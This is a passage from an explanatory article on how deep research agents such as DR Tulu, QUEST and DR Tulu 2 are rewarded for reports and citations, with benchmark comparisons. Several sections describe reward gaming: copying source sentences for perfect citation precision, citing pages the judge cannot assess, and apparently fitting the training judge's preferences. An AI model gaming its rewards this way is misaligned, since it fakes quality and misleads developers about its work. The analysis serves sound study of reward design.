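Even the search-based criteria produced a clear gain only on ScholarQA-CS2. One likely reason is that these runs trained only on scientific questions. The full training, which lasted much longer and used a wider range of questions, improved all four scores by 6 to 16 points.

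### How an agent can game a rubric

An agent can raise its score by exploiting the way the rubric measures quality. For example, if a reward measures the share of citations that support their claims, the safest way to write a supported claim is to copy a sentence from a page and cite that page. A report made entirely of copied sentences could have perfect citation precision without containing any analysis.

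DR Tulu's negative criteria are meant to penalize this. When GPT-4.1 detects copying in the attempts, it can add a criterion that deducts points for it. Suppose a lighthouse report earns 8 of 10 points, but a new criterion with a weight of −4 applies because the agent copied its sources. The score falls from 80 to 40 percent, so an original report that covers slightly less would score higher.

This protection depends on GPT-4.1 detecting the fault. It is also temporary. Once no report contains copied text, every report gets the same grade on that criterion, so the program deletes the criterion. If the agent starts copying again, GPT-4.1 has to detect it again.

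Shao and colleagues also found that a higher reward usually meant better benchmark scores within a single training run, but the run with the highest reward did not always do best on the benchmarks. They suspect that some agents had adapted to the preferences of the training judge, which was different from the benchmarks' judge. Comparing rewards is therefore an unreliable way to choose between training methods.

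The judge may not need to be stronger than the model being trained. The team repeated 1,000 steps of training using Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from, as both judge and writer of the criteria. The average score rose by 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 with the GPT models. DR Tulu's improvement therefore didn't come mainly from a more capable model passing on its knowledge through the grades.

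### QUEST's reward for reports and citations

Xie and colleagues wanted one recipe for training QUEST, a family of open agents, on both factual searches and reports. They generated about 8,000 tasks from popular search terms. For each one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 browsed the web, gathered facts and arranged the requirements for a good answer in a tree.

The tasks are either objective or open-ended. Objective tasks have requirements that a program can check one by one, including whether the answer gives its sources. Open-ended tasks call for a report, and the rubric covers instruction following, comprehensiveness, readability and insight. For these, Claude also writes a reference report, and the judge scores the agent's report alongside it. The scoring uses DeepResearch Bench's formula, which gives 0.5 to a report as good as the reference.

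That formula squeezes most reports into a narrow range, so the team converted the results into five levels of reward. The middle column shows what they mean if the reference report gets 80 out of 100:

| Comparison score | The report's own score | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 80 or more | 1 |
| 0.475 to 0.5 | 72 to 80 | 0.75 |
| 0.45 to 0.475 | 65 to 72 | 0.5 |
| 0.425 to 0.45 | 59 to 65 | 0.25 |
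| Less than 0.425 | Less than 59 | 0 |

An agent can't increase this part of the reward by improving a report that already matches the reference. The quality of Claude's reference reports therefore limits what the agent can learn from this part of the reward.

The full reward also includes citations:

reward = 0.75 × rubric + 0.25 × citations × rubric

Here "citations" is the share of citations that support their claims, leaving out any that the judge could not decide on. The second term is multiplied by the rubric reward so that an agent can't make up for a bad report with good citations. These are some of the possible results:

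| Rubric reward | Supported citations | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.875 |
| 1 | None | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 100% | 0.75 |
| 0 | 100% | 0.00 |

A report with a perfect rubric score still earns 0.75 if none of its citations support its claims, the same as a report one level lower with perfect citations. This is mainly a risk for open-ended tasks, because none of their four headings is about sources.

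The citation term also measures only precision, so a long report whose only citation is supported gets full credit. An agent could raise its score by citing pages that the judge can't assess. A report with four supported citations and one unsupported one has a citation score of 80 percent, but replacing the unsupported page with one that the judge labels "unknown" raises the score to 100 percent.

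Despite its small weight, the citation term can determine what the agent learns. Suppose eight reports all reach the top rubric level, but one has perfect citations and the other seven score 80 percent on citations. The first gets a reward of 1.00 and the others get 0.95. Under GRPO, which QUEST uses, the report with perfect citations gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single correct answer in a group of eight would get. Such ties in rubric level are probably common, since there are only five levels.

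### Grades that taught the agent nothing

Xie and colleagues tried two simpler ways of scoring reports before settling on this one. Both failed because too many reports got the same score.

At first, the judge read each report alone and marked every criterion as not satisfied, partly satisfied or satisfied. The total was close to the maximum in about half the cases. Xie and colleagues think the scores were too high because the judge had nothing to compare the report with.

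Next, the judge compared each report with one by a stronger model and recorded a win, a tie or a loss. Early in training, the agent lost nearly every time, and the scores fell toward zero.

Under GRPO, an agent learns nothing from a group of identical scores, whether high or low. QUEST's final method avoids this by giving partial credit to reports that are worse than the reference, but not by much.

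DR Tulu's judge also scores reports one at a time on a three-level scale, yet its training worked. One possible reason is that its method keeps replacing criteria that every report meets. The judges and criteria also differed, so this comparison doesn't prove that evolving rubrics solved the problem.

Xie and colleagues had no success with direct preference optimization either. In this method, a model learns from pairs of outputs, one marked as better. They used the rubric scores to choose the better report in each pair, but training was unstable and the reports did not improve. They suspect that small differences in score often didn't reflect real differences in quality.

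Grading reports is slow as well. QUEST's graders took an average of four minutes per attempt, and sometimes as long as 30. At that speed, grading the three million attempts that Wan and colleagues used just to select their short-answer questions would have taken about 200,000 hours. Many graders can work at once, but a developer who trains on reports will usually have to use far fewer attempts.

### Each recipe builds what it pays for

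The best comparison of the two approaches uses agents that started from the same model. Xie and colleagues applied their QUEST recipe to Qwen3-30B-A3B, the base model of Tongyi DeepResearch. Tongyi's synthetic training questions each have a single short answer, while QUEST's training rewards meeting lists of requirements and writing full reports.

| Benchmark | What it asks for | Tongyi DeepResearch | QUEST-30B |
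|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | One hard-to-find answer | 43.4 | 37.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answers to expert exam questions | 32.9 | 24.6 |
| GAIA | Short answers to varied tasks | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | One answer from fixed documents | 44.5 | 48.2 |
| WideSearch | Many facts at once | 37.3 | 54.2 |
| Mind2Web 2 | Answers that meet many requirements, with sources | 16.7 | 28.6 |
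| DeepResearch Bench | A report | 40.5 | 45.3 |
| LiveResearchBench | A report | 56.3 | 74.1 |

Neither reward produced the better agent overall. Tongyi did better on three of the four benchmarks whose questions have a single short answer, although its lead on GAIA is only about two questions. QUEST did better on every benchmark that required a longer answer, often by a wide margin.

The two recipes are not independent, however. QUEST learned to imitate attempts that Tongyi DeepResearch produced, with reports polished by GPT-5.2, so it started with search habits that came partly from short-answer training. The comparison shows that training on broader tasks can add a great deal to those habits, but it doesn't show that such training could replace short-answer training.

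DR Tulu's results are even more uneven. It scored 45.5 on DeepResearch Bench, slightly ahead of QUEST-30B, though it has only 8 billion parameters. But when Xie and colleagues tested it on Mind2Web 2, it succeeded on 1.6 percent of the tasks, or about two out of 120. Tongyi, trained on short answers, succeeded on ten times as many.

A report can score well on DeepResearch Bench even if it leaves things out, whereas Mind2Web 2 checks specific requirements and their sources. DR Tulu's reinforcement learning never rewarded it for getting every item on a list right. Its size may also have hurt its results, and so may its search habits, since its standard set-up allows only 10 tool calls per attempt. Its high score on reports did not reveal this weakness, so a buyer who needs complete lists should test for them directly.

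QUEST's results at each training stage suggest the same thing. For the 35-billion-parameter version, imitation improved most of the objective scores but made the reports worse. Reinforcement learning with the rubric and citation rewards then improved the reports substantially but slightly lowered scores on GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam. DR Tulu's short-answer scores rose at the equivalent stage, so training on reports can either raise or lower short-answer scores.

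None of these studies trained the same model twice, on the same questions and with the same amount of compute, changing only whether the reward came from a short answer or a graded report. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much of any difference is due to the reward.

### DR Tulu 2 and generated environments

In December 2026, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released DR Tulu 2, which learned entirely from generated questions, using collections of pages stored on local computers. The original DR Tulu had learned from real users' questions and searched the live web.

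*DR Tulu 2*, by Chen, Faria and colleagues, describes a method called DR-Anything. It starts with a collection of documents and as few as 100 "seeds," such as names or users' queries. A deep research agent explores the collection from each seed, then writes a question and a verifier to grade answers. DR-Anything also predicts what an agent might search for when answering the question, and downloads the pages those searches would find. The team used the method to build three environments, for general web search, financial filings and scientific literature.

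The main benefit of simulated search is lower cost. According to Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, one attempt at a research task often involves more than 100 searches, and a training run can involve about 10 million. In the team's comparison, search fees fell from $4,548 on the live web to $17.52 in simulation, and the average time an attempt spent waiting for results fell from 186 seconds to 0.8. DR Tulu 2 could therefore train with up to 150 tool calls per attempt.

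Skills learned in simulation carried over to the live web. The model averaged 27.5 percent there before training, 35.4 percent after training on the live web, and 38.2 percent after training in simulation. The finished 4-billion-parameter agent averaged 49.3 percent on ten benchmarks, while Tongyi DeepResearch averaged 39.6 percent. DR Tulu 2 did not learn by imitating a stronger model, so its improvement came from reinforcement learning.

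Chen and colleagues also found that agents trained with a weaker search tool searched more persistently and were more accurate on the live web than agents trained with a stronger one. Persistence matters for handling conflicting evidence because many agents fail by stopping as soon as they find an answer. Persistence alone won't make an agent check a claim, but it gives the agent more chances to find a page that contradicts the claim.

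What the agent learns beyond persistence depends on what the verifiers grade. Ai2 describes the verifiers as grading criteria and explains that agents of this kind earn rewards for the quality of their answers, which suggests that the reward doesn't depend on how the agent reached its answer. The verifiers probably check more than a name or a date, at least in the science environment, where the agent must synthesize literature. Chen and colleagues criticize earlier local environments for relying mostly on short-answer questions about particular people or things.

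The quality of the criteria is limited by the research behind them. If the agent that explored the lighthouse documents had read the visitors' guide but missed the register, its verifier would reward the answer "1869" and mark a more careful agent wrong for answering "1871." Ai2 has released the environments, so developers can check a sample of the verifiers for such errors before training.

### Which missing skills these rewards pay for

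None of these rewards has a separate term for weighing conflicting evidence, judging sources or expressing the right amount of doubt, though they may encourage some of these skills indirectly.

Of the three skills, weighing conflicting evidence is the most likely to be rewarded. GPT-4.1 is given the search results from all of DR Tulu's attempts, so it can detect conflicts among those results and write a criterion about them. QUEST's rubrics might reward this skill under "insight," but a report can also be insightful when its sources all agree.

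Shao and colleagues came close to testing this skill with 47 expert questions about genetic diseases. One measure was whether the report included a statement about how its sources relate. DR Tulu did better on this than untrained Qwen3-8B with the same search tools. But a report could satisfy the measure by stating that two studies agree, so doing well on it doesn't show that the agent can handle a real conflict between sources.

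The citation rewards in DR Tulu and QUEST depend only on whether the cited page supports the claim, so an agent gets full credit for accurately citing an unreliable page.

Rewards based on coverage may discourage an agent from admitting uncertainty. If a criterion gives points for the correct lighting date and deducts none for a wrong one, the agent has the same incentive to guess as under answer matching.

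A negative criterion for wrong dates stated as fact would discourage guessing, as a penalty for wrong short answers does. The developer also has to give some credit for a date the agent honestly describes as uncertain, or the agent will learn to leave out anything it doubts.

Such criteria only work if the judge has the evidence. Xie and colleagues tried teaching a model to find errors in finished answers without giving it any sources, and this barely helped. They think the model could spot only superficial mistakes, because catching the rest required checking the facts.

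Simulated environments could help with this, because the developer controls which pages the agent can find. For the lighthouse question, the developer could build three collections of pages. To earn full marks, a report would have to state 1871 plainly if the collection had only the register, explain the conflict if it had both the register and the visitors' guide, and call 1869 uncertain if it had only the guide. An agent that always hedged would lose points when it had only the register, and one that always sounded sure would lose them when it had only the guide.
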